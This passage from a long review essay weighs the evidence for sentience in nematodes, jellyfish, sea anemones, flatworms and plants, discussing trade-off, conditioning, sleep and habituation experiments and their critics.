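Irvine (2020), in *Developing Valid Behavioral Indicators of Animal Pain*, would reject the markers. She uses the worm as a contrast case. If the worm feels no pain, then nociceptors, trade-offs and associative learning, all of which it has, are not valid indicators of pain. She accepts that some trade-offs could provide evidence of sentience, but these would involve learning about places. A bee that remembers which feeder was hot might qualify, but a worm that encounters a ring of sugar does not. The worms in the T-maze might qualify, unless they had merely acquired a habit of bending to one side.

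The argument depends on knowing that worms feel nothing. If we are only fairly sure of that, their passing a test should make us somewhat less confident in both the test and the
belief that they feel nothing. Which should lose more of our confidence depends on which we were less sure of beforehand, so Irvine's contrast offers little to someone with no settled opinion about worms.

Tye treats the worm's small number of neurons as a defeater, a reason not to infer experience from its behaviour, like the discovery that a man who behaved normally all his life had no brain. Branding describes replies from Birch and Andrews. Birch thinks we can't know whether a missing structure is a defeater without knowing whether people who lack it still have experiences, and by then we would be relying on a theory of human consciousness and not on analogy. Andrews likewise argues that anyone who excludes an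 animal for what it lacks assumes they know what consciousness requires.

Klein and Barron's theory excludes the worm because the animal cannot head straight back to a place where it once found food, which they take as a sign that it has no model of its body in space. But to exclude it, they need to claim that such a model is necessary for experience, as well as sufficient. Branding illustrates the difference with someone who has studied only winged corkscrews and might conclude that a device without a screw cannot open a wine bottle, although one that pumps air under the cork also works. Human brains may likewise be only one way of producing experience, though this is no reason to think that the worm has another.

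Zalucki and colleagues begin by supposing that the worm is sentient and that its trade-offs show this, then ask which neurons would have to produce the feeling. Their example is the trade-off between octanol and food. A neuron is necessary for this behaviour if silencing it abolishes the behaviour, and sufficient if activating it causes the behaviour. They identify a circuit of five types of neuron, in which AIB combines signals from ASH and AWC, and RIM and AVA control the reversal. If the trade-off is evidence of a feeling, this circuit should be generating it.

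They then compare the circuit with three parts of the mammalian nervous system: a spinal reflex pathway that responds to stretched muscles, the retina, and the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what we see. All three have layers of neurons in roughly the same arrangement, and none seems to produce experience by itself. A tetraplegic patient felt sensations of body position when researchers stimulated the cortex directly, and people see flashes when a current bypasses the retina and stimulates the optic nerve. Zalucki and colleagues conclude that such a circuit isn't enough for experience, and that trade-offs are therefore not good evidence of it.

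The comparison has weaknesses. They acknowledge that no study has tested the octanol response after selectively altering RIM or AVA, so they have to infer the two neurons' roles from other experiments. Worms without RIM can still make long reversals. The resemblance to the visual cortex is also loose, because feedback connections outnumber forward ones in the mammalian visual pathway, whereas forward connections are more common in the worm.

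Even if the worm's circuit matched the human retina more closely, that would show only that such a circuit is not enough for a person to see or feel. The human retina sends signals to a brain, where most of the processing happens. The worm has little or no further processing of this kind, and whether it would need higher centres like ours to have experiences is still in dispute.

Their second argument does not depend on anatomy. Even if a feeling causes a certain behaviour in people, it may not cause the same behaviour in a worm, because one behaviour can have several causes. This is correct, and it refutes the view that trade-offs prove sentience. Under Tye's more modest rule, other evidence can block the inference. A simple circuit is such evidence, because it suggests that a worm without feelings might make the trade-off just as readily. If so, the trade-off is no longer a reason to believe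 that worms are sentient, though the circuit is not a reason to deny it.

### Seven ways to make a trade-off

Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, want to keep trade-offs as a marker of sentience but be more selective about which ones count, based on the mechanism behind the behaviour. By "sentience" they mean only experiences that feel good or bad. They think it would be wrong to abandon a test because the worm passes it, since nobody can rule out worm sentience confidently enough to justify that.

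They admit that the link between trade-offs and feeling is poorly established even in people. It is unclear whether anyone has investigated if consciousness helps people make trade-offs. Nor does anyone know how far the animals that make trade-offs are the same ones that pass other proposed tests, such as trace conditioning. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, credits Matthias Michel with a convincing challenge to the inference from trace conditioning to consciousness.

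Pain may even make trade-offs harder. In the 1990s Michel Cabanac and a colleague had thirsty rats go through a cold tunnel to reach a sweetened drink. The rats drank steadily more as the tunnel got warmer and as the drink got sweeter. Cabanac concluded that rats convert cold and sweetness into a common currency of pleasure and displeasure, and carry on while the total feels good. Brown doubts that feelings work like this. Pain grabs attention, and people in pain do worse at telling high tones from low ones. Someone who has just stubbed a toe is poorly placed to weigh options, so a smooth trade-off isn't an obvious sign of pain.

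Brown and Birch therefore distinguish seven possible mechanisms. They discuss an experiment in which bumblebees chose between cool feeders and uncomfortably hot ones. When both kinds offered the same sugar, nearly all the bees went to the cool feeders. When the hot feeders offered much richer sugar, most of the bees put up with the heat. The table shows how an animal might make that choice under each mechanism.

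| Mechanism | How the animal would choose a feeder | Involves sentience? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | It considers the pain and the pleasure, along with anything else relevant, in an explicit decision | Yes |
| Automatic affective competition | It feels, imagines or remembers both at once, and the stronger feeling wins | Yes |
| Attention capture | The two compete before it feels either; it feels only the winner, which drives what it does | Yes |
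| Affectively learned habits | Past pains and pleasures have trained a habit; it need feel nothing when it chooses | Yes |
| Unconscious capture | Two unfelt states compete, and one suppresses the other | No |
| Unconsciously learned habits | A reward signal that it does not feel has trained a habit | No |
| Fixed decision rule | Evolution has given it an inflexible rule for responding to particular inputs | No |

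Some species of parasitic wasp, which lay their eggs in other insects, use a fixed rule to decide when to leave one patch of hosts for another. The chance that a wasp leaves depends on how many hosts it has met. On average, this rule comes close to the best choice, though the wasp need not find any patch good or bad.

Brown and Birch use the worm to illustrate unconscious capture, since hunger suppresses its sensitivity to the sugar. They see no sign that the worm represents food, rather than reacting to a smell that usually comes with food, or that it represents its own condition. The bees chose where to land before they could feel the heat or taste the sugar, so they must have relied on something they had learned. In a follow-up with only ten bees, the pattern held when the feeders were empty. Hermit crabs judge a shell by its size, weight, fit and colour, using memory, sight and touch.

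From this Brown and Birch conclude that the trade-offs found so far in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees have some of the features that would make them evidence of sentience, and that those in nematodes have none. The claim about nematodes seems too strong. The features they list include integration across several senses or over time, and interaction with memory. The worm combines a smell with the effect of concentrated sugar, through a chemical signal that builds up over minutes, and Brown and Birch mention that earlier encounters with harmful stimuli change its choices. They could answer that this integration is crude, but then the worm's case would be weaker than the bee's only in degree.

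A harder problem is that the table's rows for attention capture and unconscious capture describe the same structure, in which two states compete and one suppresses the other. They differ only in whether the winning state is felt. When pain drives everything else out of a person's mind, it suppresses other states too, and the person certainly feels the pain. Finding suppression in the worm therefore does not show which row it belongs in. Brown and Birch put the worm's mechanism among the unconscious ones because it is so simple and seems to represent so little. That is a reasonable bet, but it depends on a view about what experience requires, and a marker was supposed to let us judge without such a view.

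### Larger animals once their circuits are known

In a commentary on Birch, the neurobiologist Björn Brembs points out that once we know the worm's circuit, its trade-off between hunger and the risk of drying out reduces to a single inhibitory synapse. The same pattern has turned up in fruit flies, where rising dopamine during courtship gradually suppresses the neurons that detect threats. Brembs attributes the fly's persistence in the face of danger to a shift in its values, though an observer might suppose that it had weighed the risk against the chance to mate. He warns that the behaviour behind every criterion could likewise reduce to simple mechanisms as neurobiologists map more circuits.

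Zalucki and colleagues extend their argument to mammals. When a mouse goes without food, its stomach releases a hormone that activates a group of neurons in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. The connection from these neurons to another part of the hypothalamus is necessary and sufficient for the mouse to look for food and eat. They suggest that circuits like this one, rather than the feeling of hunger, explain the behaviour, and they expect the same to hold once researchers have worked out what the cortex contributes.

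The same reasoning applies to humans. If explaining behaviour by neurons leaves nothing for a feeling to explain, then a complete map of the human brain would show that nobody has ever eaten because they felt hungry. One way to avoid this conclusion is to hold that felt hunger is something certain neurons do, so that describing the neurons also describes the feeling. But then a description of the worm's neurons does not exclude feeling either. Zalucki and colleagues claim only that we cannot assume experience has a function in trade-offs, not that it has no function at all. Even so, being able to explain a worm's behaviour by its neurons is no reason to treat worms differently from mice.

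A sceptic has a better argument in how little the worm's circuit may do. A thermostat that switches off the heating when a window is open also balances two signals, and we don't think it is sentient. If the worm's circuit does little more than that, its behaviour is weak evidence of sentience, whether or not we have a map of the circuit. The argument applies to a larger animal only if that animal's circuit is as simple. The bee's probably isn't, since it has to store information about feeders the bee is not touching. The fly's circuit, at least during courtship, looks more like the worm's. The hermit crab's could turn out to be simple or complex once somebody traces how the crab weighs keeping its shell against avoiding a shock.

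## Jellyfish and sea anemones: learning and sleep without a central brain

About 180 of the nematode's 302 neurons lie around its throat, where most of its signals can be combined, but a sea anemone has no such centre. Anemones, jellyfish, corals and the freshwater polyp *Hydra* are cnidarians, the sister group to the one that includes worms, insects and vertebrates. Since 2017 researchers have reported sleep in several cnidarians and associative learning in two.

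### Nerve nets and rhopalia

In a nerve net, neurons connect with their neighbours all over the body, and a signal can spread through them in any direction. Ravi Nath and colleagues point out in *The Jellyfish Cassiopea Exhibits a Sleep-like State* (2017) that these neurons fire electrical impulses and communicate across synapses, as vertebrate neurons do.

Many cnidarians also have several centres where signals come together. According to *Setting the Pace*, box jellyfish have one, called a rhopalium, in each quarter of the body, and nerve nets and a ring nerve carry signals between them. In *Tripedalia cystophora*, a box jellyfish about a centimetre across, each rhopalium is a stalked knob with six eyes, so the animal has 24. Two of the six have lenses, and *Cubozoan genome illuminates functional diversification of opsins and photoreceptor evolution* describes the others as a pair of pits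 and a pair of slits. Each rhopalium also contains a pacemaker that sets the rhythm of swimming.

Each of the animal's four rhopalia has 1,000 neurons, and Nautilus' *How to Learn Without a Brain* (2023) gives a total of 4,000 for the four. News reports often mistakenly give 1,000 as the figure for the whole animal.

Whether *Tripedalia* is "brainless" depends partly on how "brain" is defined. In its press release *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023), the University of Copenhagen says that it has no centralised brain but does have four "brain-like structures". Klein and Barron do not count jellyfish as sentient because jellyfish lack a centre, but that describes an anemone better than it describes *Tripedalia*.

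### The box jellyfish in a striped tank

*Tripedalia* hunts tiny crustaceans among the underwater roots of mangrove trees, which can damage its one-cell-thick skin. *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation* describes how the jellyfish avoids the roots. When an obstacle appears, it pulses faster, the side of its bell facing the obstacle contracts late, and the bell's opening bulges towards the obstacle. The jellyfish then turns and swims away.

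It judges a root's distance by contrast. In clear water a dark root is near and a pale one is far, but in murky water even a near root looks pale. Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues suspected that the jellyfish learn what distance a given contrast indicates on a given day, and published a test of this in *Current Biology* in 2023.

Researchers put jellyfish in a round tank 16 centimetres across, with one of three patterns on its wall, and filmed them for seven and a half minutes. Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn* gives the figures for the 12 animals that saw grey and white stripes, and Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain* (2023) describes all three conditions.

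| Wall | What it imitated | Collisions | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white stripes | Roots close by | Almost none | Slightly greater distance from the wall; no more avoidance turns than before |
| Grey and white stripes | Roots far away | Fell from 1.8 to 0.78 a minute | Average distance rose from 2.5 to 3.6 cm; avoidance turns quadrupled |
| Plain grey | No visible roots | Continued throughout | No learning |

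A point chosen at random in a circle of this size is on average about 2.7 centimetres from the edge. The jellyfish shown grey stripes therefore began about as far from the wall, on average, as they would have been if they had ignored it. Garm says that they learned after three to five bumps, which would take two or three minutes at the starting rate.

The other two tanks exclude some simpler explanations. Jellyfish in the plain grey tank did not improve, so tiredness or getting used to the tank does not explain why those with grey stripes hit the wall less often. Those with black stripes did not start to turn away more often, which suggests that seeing stripes is not enough, although they were already avoiding the wall so well that they had little room to improve. These jellyfish did move slightly further from the wall, so part of the gain with grey stripes may have had nothing to do with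 bumping.

Sensitisation is harder to rule out. Bumps might make a jellyfish respond more strongly to anything it sees, including pale stripes, without it learning to associate the stripes with bumps. The plain grey tank cannot test this, because it gave the animals nothing to respond to. A proper unpaired control would present grey stripes and bumps at unrelated times, which is hard to arrange because the jellyfish cause the bumps themselves.

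The researchers could control the timing in their second experiment. They cut single rhopalia from jellyfish and kept them in seawater, where they stay active for a while. According to Oceanbites' *Thinking out of the box*, each rhopalium faced a screen on which a pale grey bar seemed to approach, and at first it did not respond. The researchers then paired the bar with a weak electric pulse to mimic the sensation of a collision. After five training sessions, the rhopalium responded to the bar with a rapid burst of pacemaker signals, like those that make an intact jellyfish turn away. When the researchers gave the bar and the pulse separately, the pacemaker became no more responsive than normal.

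The experiment on detached rhopalia is better evidence of association than the tank experiment, but it concerns a different kind of learning. A detached rhopalium cannot swim away from anything, so the experiment looks more like classical conditioning than learning from the results of one's own actions. In his commentary *Associative learning* (2023), Ken Cheng, who studies animal behaviour at Macquarie University, credits the work with the first convincing demonstration of this second kind of learning in a cnidarian. The evidence for that claim has to come from the whole animals in the tank. Brembs told Science News that he would like the result to be true, but that there were few jellyfish and their performance varied.

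In Scientific American's *These Adorable Jellyfish Show Learning Doesn’t Even Require a Brain*, two other neuroscientists asked for further tests. Catharine Rankin wants to know whether the jellyfish would stop avoiding the stripes if the bumps stopped, and Christie Sahley wants to know how long the memory lasts. Garm believes wild jellyfish relearn the contrast each day. If so, they should be able to revise what they have learned, as unlimited associative learning requires.

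### Conditioning a sea anemone

Before 2023 there was little evidence that any cnidarian learned by association. Scientific American reports that Cheng's 2021 review of cnidarian learning found only a handful of studies that had tested for this, all on sea anemones. One older experiment had reported that anemones learned to contract at a light that predicted a shock. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* notes that later results did not replicate this finding, and concludes that associative learning had mostly not appeared outside the Bilateria, the group that includes worms, insects and vertebrates.

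Botton-Amiot, Martinez and Sprecher tried again with the starlet sea anemone in *Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis* (2023). The anemone has no eyes, though light affects its daily rhythm and when it spawns. They shocked it with a six-volt pulse lasting about a second, from two needles held near its mouth without touching it. The anemone pulls in its tentacles at once and stretches out again within three minutes.

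The paired group received light and shock together 20 times over 50 minutes. A second, unpaired group received the same lights and shocks at different times, a third received only light and a fourth only shocks. Ten minutes later the researchers turned on the light alone for a minute and filmed the animals. Scorers who did not know which group they were watching counted how many retracted. In the paired group 26 of 36 retracted (72 per cent), compared with 11 of 36 in the unpaired group (30 per cent), 11 per cent in the light-only group and 8 per cent in the shock-only group. Before training, 19 per cent had retracted.

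General sensitisation is an unlikely explanation, since animals in the shock-only group received just as many shocks and mostly ignored the light. The unpaired group is a fairer comparison because it experienced both stimuli. Unpaired training can teach animals that light means no shock, which would exaggerate the effect of pairing. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since the unpaired animals retracted more often than those in the other control groups.

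The statistical test treated every animal as independent, but the anemones were kept in dishes of 18, with two dishes per group, so a disturbance to one dish could have affected many of them. The team ran five more experiments with smaller dishes and used software to measure each animal's length. During the light, 49 per cent of 84 paired animals shortened by more than a tenth, compared with 24 per cent of 82 unpaired ones. The paired group's figure may be lower than before because the software did not count small retractions that a trained observer can see. Pairing roughly doubled the response by either method.

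### The flatworms that did not learn

Planarians are small freshwater flatworms that can regrow from pieces. Unlike cnidarians, they have a brain, with 10,000 to 12,000 neurons. They were once a famous example of learning in a simple animal. In 1955 James McConnell and Robert Thompson reported that planarians learned to contract or turn at a light that came before a shock. Researchers later claimed that worms kept their memories after losing their heads and growing new ones, and even that a worm could acquire a memory by eating a trained worm.

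Those claims damaged the field's reputation, but the basic conditioning result seemed much better supported. One review counted 36 successes with light and shock and seven published failures. Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026), in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, could not reproduce the result.

They began with a protocol from the 1960s by Allan Jacobson, because it had the best controls. Twelve worms received 125 three-second flashes of light, with a shock in the last second of each. Another 12 received flashes and shocks separately. In Jacobson's experiment, worms had contracted at the light 1.4 more times in each successive block of 25 trials. In the new experiment, the number of contractions hardly changed between blocks, and the worms that received flashes and shocks together responded no more than those that received them separately.

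The researchers next tried a protocol based on fear conditioning in rodents, which spread 24 pairings over four days. Neither human scorers nor software that measured the worms' shapes found any learning. Finally, the researchers replaced either the ordinary light or the shock with ultraviolet light, which planarians avoid in nature, but this also failed. The origin of the worms made no difference. Some came from the Michigan river where McConnell is thought to have collected his, though all of these descended from a single worm that the researchers had repeatedly cut up and allowed to regrow.

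Scorers also had trouble deciding what counted as a response. In the repeat of Jacobson's experiment, two scorers agreed on 92 per cent of trials, but in about 90 of every 100 trials neither saw a contraction. Both saw one in about two trials, and only one scorer did in about eight. When at least one of them saw a contraction, the other agreed only about a fifth of the time. In a sample from the rodent-style experiment, two scorers agreed on 87 per cent of trials about contractions during the shock itself. Observers could evidently recognise a strong contraction, so the disputed movements during the light may have been little more than ordinary wriggling.

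Some of the old studies reported high agreement between scorers, but much of their footage and data is lost or unavailable. Kelso and colleagues do not claim that planarians cannot learn. They did not test mazes or learning from the results of an action, and they say the worms may have changed since the 1960s or the old papers may have left out an important detail. Bias towards publishing successes may explain some of the old results, but they doubt it explains all of them, because several laboratories reported the effect independently.

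Each of the cnidarian results comes from one research group. The flatworm result was hard to reproduce despite a long list of successes, and cnidarians have very few. The newer experiments have better measurements, since a collision with a wall is hard to misjudge and the anemone scorers did not know which animals had been trained, but another laboratory still needs to repeat them.

Unnatural stimuli may not explain the flatworms' failure, because the anemones learned with light and electric shock, the same kinds of stimulus that failed with flatworms, and the flatworms also failed with ultraviolet light. Still, Bielecki attributes his success with jellyfish partly to using a task that matters to them in the wild, and Kelso and colleagues recommend that future flatworm studies do something similar.

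The results also suggest that simple conditioning is a poor measure of nervous complexity. At face value, worms with 302 neurons, anemones with no brain and a piece of jellyfish with 1,000 neurons all learn, while flatworms with a brain and ten times as many neurons do not. Success depends on whether experimenters have found two stimuli that the animal can connect and a response they can reliably recognise. A failed experiment is therefore weak evidence that an animal cannot learn, and even weaker evidence that it has no experiences.

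### Sleep in a nerve net

Biologists define sleep by behaviour. A sleeping animal is inactive and responds more slowly than when awake, but it can be roused quickly, which distinguishes sleep from a coma. If something keeps it awake, it makes up for the lost sleep later.

The upside-down jellyfish *Cassiopea* suits such tests because it mostly stays in one place on the sea floor, pulsing about once a second. Nath and colleagues found that it meets all three criteria. Scientific American reports that at night its pulse rate fell by a third and it responded much more slowly to food or movement. To keep the jellyfish awake, the researchers squirted them with water for ten seconds every two minutes, according to Popular Science's *These jellyfish don’t have brains, but still somehow seem to sleep*. They did this for six or 12 hours, and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute reports that the animals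 were less active the next day, then returned to normal.

Abrams, Ohdera and colleagues (2025), in *Sleeping upside-down*, tested whether slow pulsing is a separate state. They let *Cassiopea* settle on a platform, then dropped the platform to leave the animals floating. Animals that had been pulsing slowly took longer to begin swimming down. When the researchers repeated the drop within two minutes, this difference disappeared, as expected if the first drop had woken the animals. By this measure, *Cassiopea* slept for about 70 per cent of the night and napped briefly around midday.

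Abrams and colleagues also kept some jellyfish awake with five minutes of light every 25 minutes. These rested more the next day too, so the extra rest after a night of water jets may not be simply exhaustion from fighting the water. The team then identified a gene whose activity rose after sleep loss. Suppressing it made the jellyfish sleep during the day, so the gene normally helps to keep them awake. It codes for part of a receptor that resembles the acetylcholine receptors involved in mammalian sleep, though nobody has documented acetylcholine in cnidarians.

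Another complication is that *Cassiopea* has algae living in its tissues, which feed it by photosynthesis. Its quiet nights could be an adaptation to the algae, since activity yields less energy after dark. Researchers don't yet know whether the nightly rest evolved independently of the algae (Fraigne, Torontali and Pressey 2026, *Looking back*). The answer would have more bearing on why the jellyfish sleeps than on whether it does.

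In a 2026 *Nature Communications* paper, Aguillon and colleagues reported sleep in the sea anemone *Nematostella* too. Both it and the jellyfish *Cassiopea* sleep for about a third of the day, according to Scimex's *Jellyfish and sea anemones appear to sleep like we do*, but the jellyfish is active by day and the anemone by night. Light helps time the jellyfish's sleep, and an internal clock helps time the anemone's. In both, DNA damage in neurons built up during waking and fell during sleep. When the researchers used outside stressors to cause more damage, the animals slept more, according to Nature Asia. This suggests that sleep may have evolved to protect neurons from the damage that builds up during waking.

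*Hydra* also has a sleep-like state. Melatonin and the neurotransmitter GABA, which both help regulate sleep in mammals, make it rest more. Dopamine does too, although it keeps mammals awake. Fraigne and colleagues point out that sponges and placozoans (tiny flat animals without neurons) have some of the molecules that regulate sleep in other animals, but nobody has properly tested whether they sleep.

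### Learning and sleep as evidence of experience

A case for jellyfish experience could begin with Tye's rule of "same effect, same cause". A person who walks into a glass door looks out for it next time because the collision hurt. The jellyfish also avoids something after hitting it, which requires connecting what it sees with what it feels against its body. If *Tripedalia* learns from the results of its own swimming, it has a better claim than the nematode to the LSE's marker for associative learning, although the turn it makes was already part of its behaviour.

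The experiment on isolated rhopalia weakens this case, because a fragment of the animal could apparently learn in a dish, much as rats' spinal cords can once cut off from the brain. Bielecki suggests that learning is a basic function of neurons, or at least of small circuits. If he is right, we should expect associative learning in almost any nervous tissue, whether or not it feels anything. Finding it in a jellyfish or a detached rhopalium would then barely change the odds that either is sentient.

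Richer learning might be better evidence, and isolated rhopalia would suit such tests because the experimenter controls everything they see. To test for trace conditioning, researchers could make the bar vanish a second before the electric pulse, so that the rhopalia had to connect events across a gap. The anemones did not have to do this because they received light and shock at the same moment. Researchers could also change which of two patterns comes with the pulse. If 1,000 neurons in a dish passed every test for unlimited associative learning, Ginsburg and Jablonka would have to accept that the dish contained a conscious subject or stop treating such learning as a marker of consciousness. If only the intact animal passed, the case for jellyfish experience would be much stronger than it is now.

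Sleep in a jellyfish does not show that the animal is conscious when awake, because the behavioural criteria for sleep require only that it be more active and responsive when awake. Sleep seems relevant to sentience because people normally lose consciousness in dreamless sleep, which might suggest that an animal that sleeps has consciousness to lose. Nath and his colleague Claire Bedbrook told Scientific American that they favour the idea that every animal with neurons sleeps, perhaps because neurons use so much energy. Neither saving energy nor repairing DNA seems to require experience. Paul Sternberg, who worked on the *Cassiopea* study, wonders whether sleep requires neurons or even more than one cell. If sponges, which have no neurons, were found to sleep, it would be even harder to treat sleep as a sign of experience.

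Sleep could still help researchers test other proposals. If they thought a pattern of nerve-net activity was a sign of experience, they could check whether it faded when *Cassiopea* slept. Andrews's working hypothesis needs comparisons of this kind. This test would not be decisive, though, because people have experiences when they dream.

### One subject or four?

If *Tripedalia* has experiences, it isn't obvious whether there is one subject or four. Each rhopalium has its own eyes and pacemaker, and can apparently learn without the others. If such learning were a sign of experience, each rhopalium would seem to qualify as a separate subject.

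But a part that can work alone is not necessarily a separate subject while it is connected to the rest. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to treat severe epilepsy, and the child remains conscious. Few people conclude from this that an intact brain contains two subjects. The four rhopalia are also connected, and Scientific American reports that they take turns controlling the nervous system.

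Steering depends on more than one rhopalium. In experiments described in *Velarium control and visual steering in box jellyfish*, the muscular rim of an intact *Tripedalia* changed shape according to the direction of what the animal saw. The rim still did this in jellyfish with three rhopalia, though less consistently. Jellyfish with only one could no longer respond to direction.

This shows that the rhopalia jointly control where the animal goes, but not that they share a point of view. Four rowers who each see only part of the water can turn a boat by pulling at different strengths, and a single rower with one oar cannot steer nearly as well. Similarly, if each rhopalium sends its own signal and the muscles respond to the combination, nothing in the jellyfish needs to see the whole scene.

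Botton-Amiot has asked whether a jellyfish that loses a rhopalium also loses what that rhopalium learned. An experimenter could test this by training an intact jellyfish with only one rhopalium able to see the stripes, then covering that rhopalium and uncovering the others. If the jellyfish still avoided the stripes, the memory must have spread or been stored somewhere all four rhopalia share. If it bumped into the wall again, the memory was probably confined to the trained rhopalium.

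Shared memory would be evidence for a single subject but wouldn't prove it, because separate subjects can pass information to each other. Local memory wouldn't prove that there were four subjects, because one subject could have a memory that it can reach only through certain eyes. If the memory transferred slowly or only in part, it would be unclear why there should be exactly one subject or exactly four.

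*Nematostella* has no rhopalia that could each be counted as a subject. The only obvious candidate is the whole animal, but its nerve net has no place where all the signals come together, and any smaller patch of the net would be an arbitrary choice. Anyone who thinks an anemone is one subject has to explain what unites it, and sharing a body is not enough if a single *Tripedalia* might contain four subjects.

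## Plants: learning experiments, anaesthetics and the claim of sentience

Sea anemones have neurons but no brain. Plants have neither, and most biologists consider that reason enough to think they feel nothing. Paco Calvo, a philosopher who directs the Minimal Intelligence Laboratory (MINT Lab) at the University of Murcia in Spain, thinks the question should be tested with experiments. He and others who take plant sentience seriously point to electrical signals in plants, experiments in which plants seem to learn, and anaesthetics, which stop movement in plants as well as in people.

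The subject has had a poor reputation since the 1970s, when the bestseller *The Secret Life of Plants* claimed that plants prefer Beethoven and can read minds. *Plant cognition after Darwin* recounts that two defenders of the mind-reading claim told critics they would have to develop empathy with plants to understand it. Scientists were wary of the field for years afterwards.

### Signals without neurons

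An action potential is a short electrical pulse that a cell produces either in full or not at all. In an animal neuron, it begins when sodium rushes into the cell. Plants lack the sodium channels for this and use other ions. According to *Potassium extrusion by plant cells*, calcium inside a liverwort cell rises first and very likely opens channels that let negatively charged ions out. A plant's pulse typically lasts seconds, compared with about a thousandth of a second in a neuron.

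Only a few seed plants seem able to transmit action potentials. One is *Mimosa pudica*, the "sensitive plant", whose leaflets fold when touched. When an action potential reaches the swollen joints that hold the leaflets, calcium rises sharply in the joints, water moves from one side of each joint to the other, and the leaflets fold.

Injury sets off another kind of signal. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* summarises work by Toyota and colleagues, who found that glutamate acts as a wound signal in thale cress, a small weed that botanists use as their standard laboratory plant. The glutamate opens channels that start a wave of calcium. The wave spreads to distant, undamaged leaves, which then switch on their defences.

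Glutamate also carries signals between neurons in our brains, so some botanists take its presence in plants as a hint of cognition. *Cell consciousness* replies that glutamate evolved before nervous systems did. Neurons took over a molecule that cells were already using, so its presence in a leaf is unsurprising.

Hardly anyone disputes that the wound signal exists, but people disagree about whether to call it information processing in a cognitive sense or sophisticated physiology without a mind. The same is true of other abilities that *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* lists. Thale cress changes its defences in response to the vibrations of a chewing insect but not to other vibrations, and dodder, a parasitic vine, finds its hosts by their scent.

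The Venus flytrap uses signals like these to catch insects. Each trap has a few stiff hairs inside. When an insect bends one, ion channels at the hair open and an action potential spreads across the trap. At room temperature, the trap needs two touches and then shuts in a fraction of a second, as *Gravity Affects the Closure of the Traps in Dionaea muscipula* describes. The second touch must come within about half a minute of the first, so the trap must keep some trace of the first touch. Calcium is a good candidate. Researchers who made it visible in living flytraps found that each touch raises the calcium level in the trap's cells, and that the level then gradually falls.

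A calculation with invented numbers shows why this is enough. Suppose each touch adds 10 units of calcium, the level halves every ten seconds, and the trap shuts at 12 units.

| Time between touches | Calcium left from the first | Calcium after the second | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5 | 15 | Shuts |
| 20 seconds | 2.5 | 12.5 | Shuts |
| 30 seconds | 1.25 | 11.25 | Stays open |

A bucket with a small hole could also release a trap on the second touch if each touch added a jug of water and a float triggered the release. The bucket would do this without representing the number two. Warm flytraps close after a single touch. In this example, that would happen if heat lowered the calcium threshold from 12 to 10 or made each touch release more calcium.

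The flytrap keeps counting touches after its trap has shut. A struggling insect keeps hitting the hairs and setting off action potentials until it stops moving. Jennifer Böhm and colleagues reported in 2016 that more than three action potentials are needed to switch on the genes for digestive enzymes, and that more touches make these genes more active. The flytrap therefore makes little enzyme for a raindrop or a dead leaf, and more for a large, lively insect than for a small one.

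### Mimosa plants that stopped folding

Botanists have long known that *Mimosa* responds less when it is touched repeatedly. Botany One's *What a plant learns the curious case of Mimosa pudica* reports that the specimens at Kew Gardens no longer fold when visitors touch them, because so many people have done so.

In 2014 the ecologist Monica Gagliano and three colleagues tested for habituation in *Mimosa* plants by dropping them in their pots 15 centimetres onto foam every few seconds. Discover's *Garden greenery is brainier than you think* reports that the plants folded their leaves after the first drop, but some began to reopen them after only four to six drops in a session of 60. By the end of the training, the leaves stayed open. Plants in dim light stopped folding their leaves sooner than plants in bright light. When the researchers dropped the plants again 28 days later, the leaves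 still hardly folded.

Fatigue is the obvious alternative to learning. Folding uses up a store of ions and water pressure, and a plant that falls every few seconds has little time to restore it. The researchers therefore shook some of the plants, and these folded again, which showed that their joints could still move. But Taiz objected that the shaking was much stronger than the drop, so tired plants might still have folded in response to it. If the plants had folded again when dropped after the shaking, that would have been stronger evidence against fatigue.

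Either explanation could account for the difference between plants in dim and bright light. Folded leaves catch less light, so a plant in dim light would benefit from ceasing to fold sooner. But it also has less energy, so it might tire sooner.

The 28-day result is better evidence because fatigue should not last for a month, but it could still reflect something other than a memory of the drop. *Touch, light, wounding* notes that repeated mechanical stress changes a plant's shape and growth rate over time. Hundreds of falls might also make a plant less sensitive to disturbance in general.

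Habituation is the simplest kind of learning. Psychologists had been trying since the 1960s to show associative learning in plants, mostly with *Mimosa*. Abramson and Chicas-Mosier (2016), in *Learning in Plants*, trace these early experiments to comparative psychologists who wanted to know how widespread conditioning was among living things. Adelman (2018), in *On the Conditioning of Plants*, reviewed these experiments and found mixed results, with none of the positive ones replicated.

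### Peas in a Y-shaped maze

In *Learning by Association in Plants* (2016), Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues tried to condition pea seedlings as Pavlov had conditioned dogs. Blue light, which peas grow towards, replaced Pavlov's food, and a breeze from a small fan replaced the signal that food was coming.

Each seedling grew in the dark at the bottom of a Y-shaped pipe. Three times a day for three days, a fan blew for an hour, the fan and a light ran together for half an hour, and then the light stayed on alone for another half hour. For some seedlings the fan and light were always in the same arm, and for others they were always in opposite arms. The light moved between the arms from session to session, so only the position of the fan predicted where the light would come on next.

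On the fourth day the seedlings reached the fork. The researchers left 19 of them undisturbed in the dark, and all 19 grew into the arm where the light had last been. The other 26 had the fan but no light, and the researchers placed the fan so that it predicted light in the arm opposite the one where the light had last been. Eight of the 13 plants trained with fan and light together (62 per cent) grew towards the fan, while nine of the 13 trained with the two apart (69 per cent) grew away from it.

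The difference between the two sets of plants is large, but it shows only that the fan had some effect. If the fan merely cancelled the pull of the last light, each seedling would grow left or right at random, and about half would seem to have learned. In this experiment 17 out of 26 did, and 26 coin tosses produce at least 17 heads about one time in twelve. A pilot with lights on in both arms and a fan in one had shown that peas are neither drawn to the fan nor repelled by it, but it had not tested whether the fan disrupts an existing preference.

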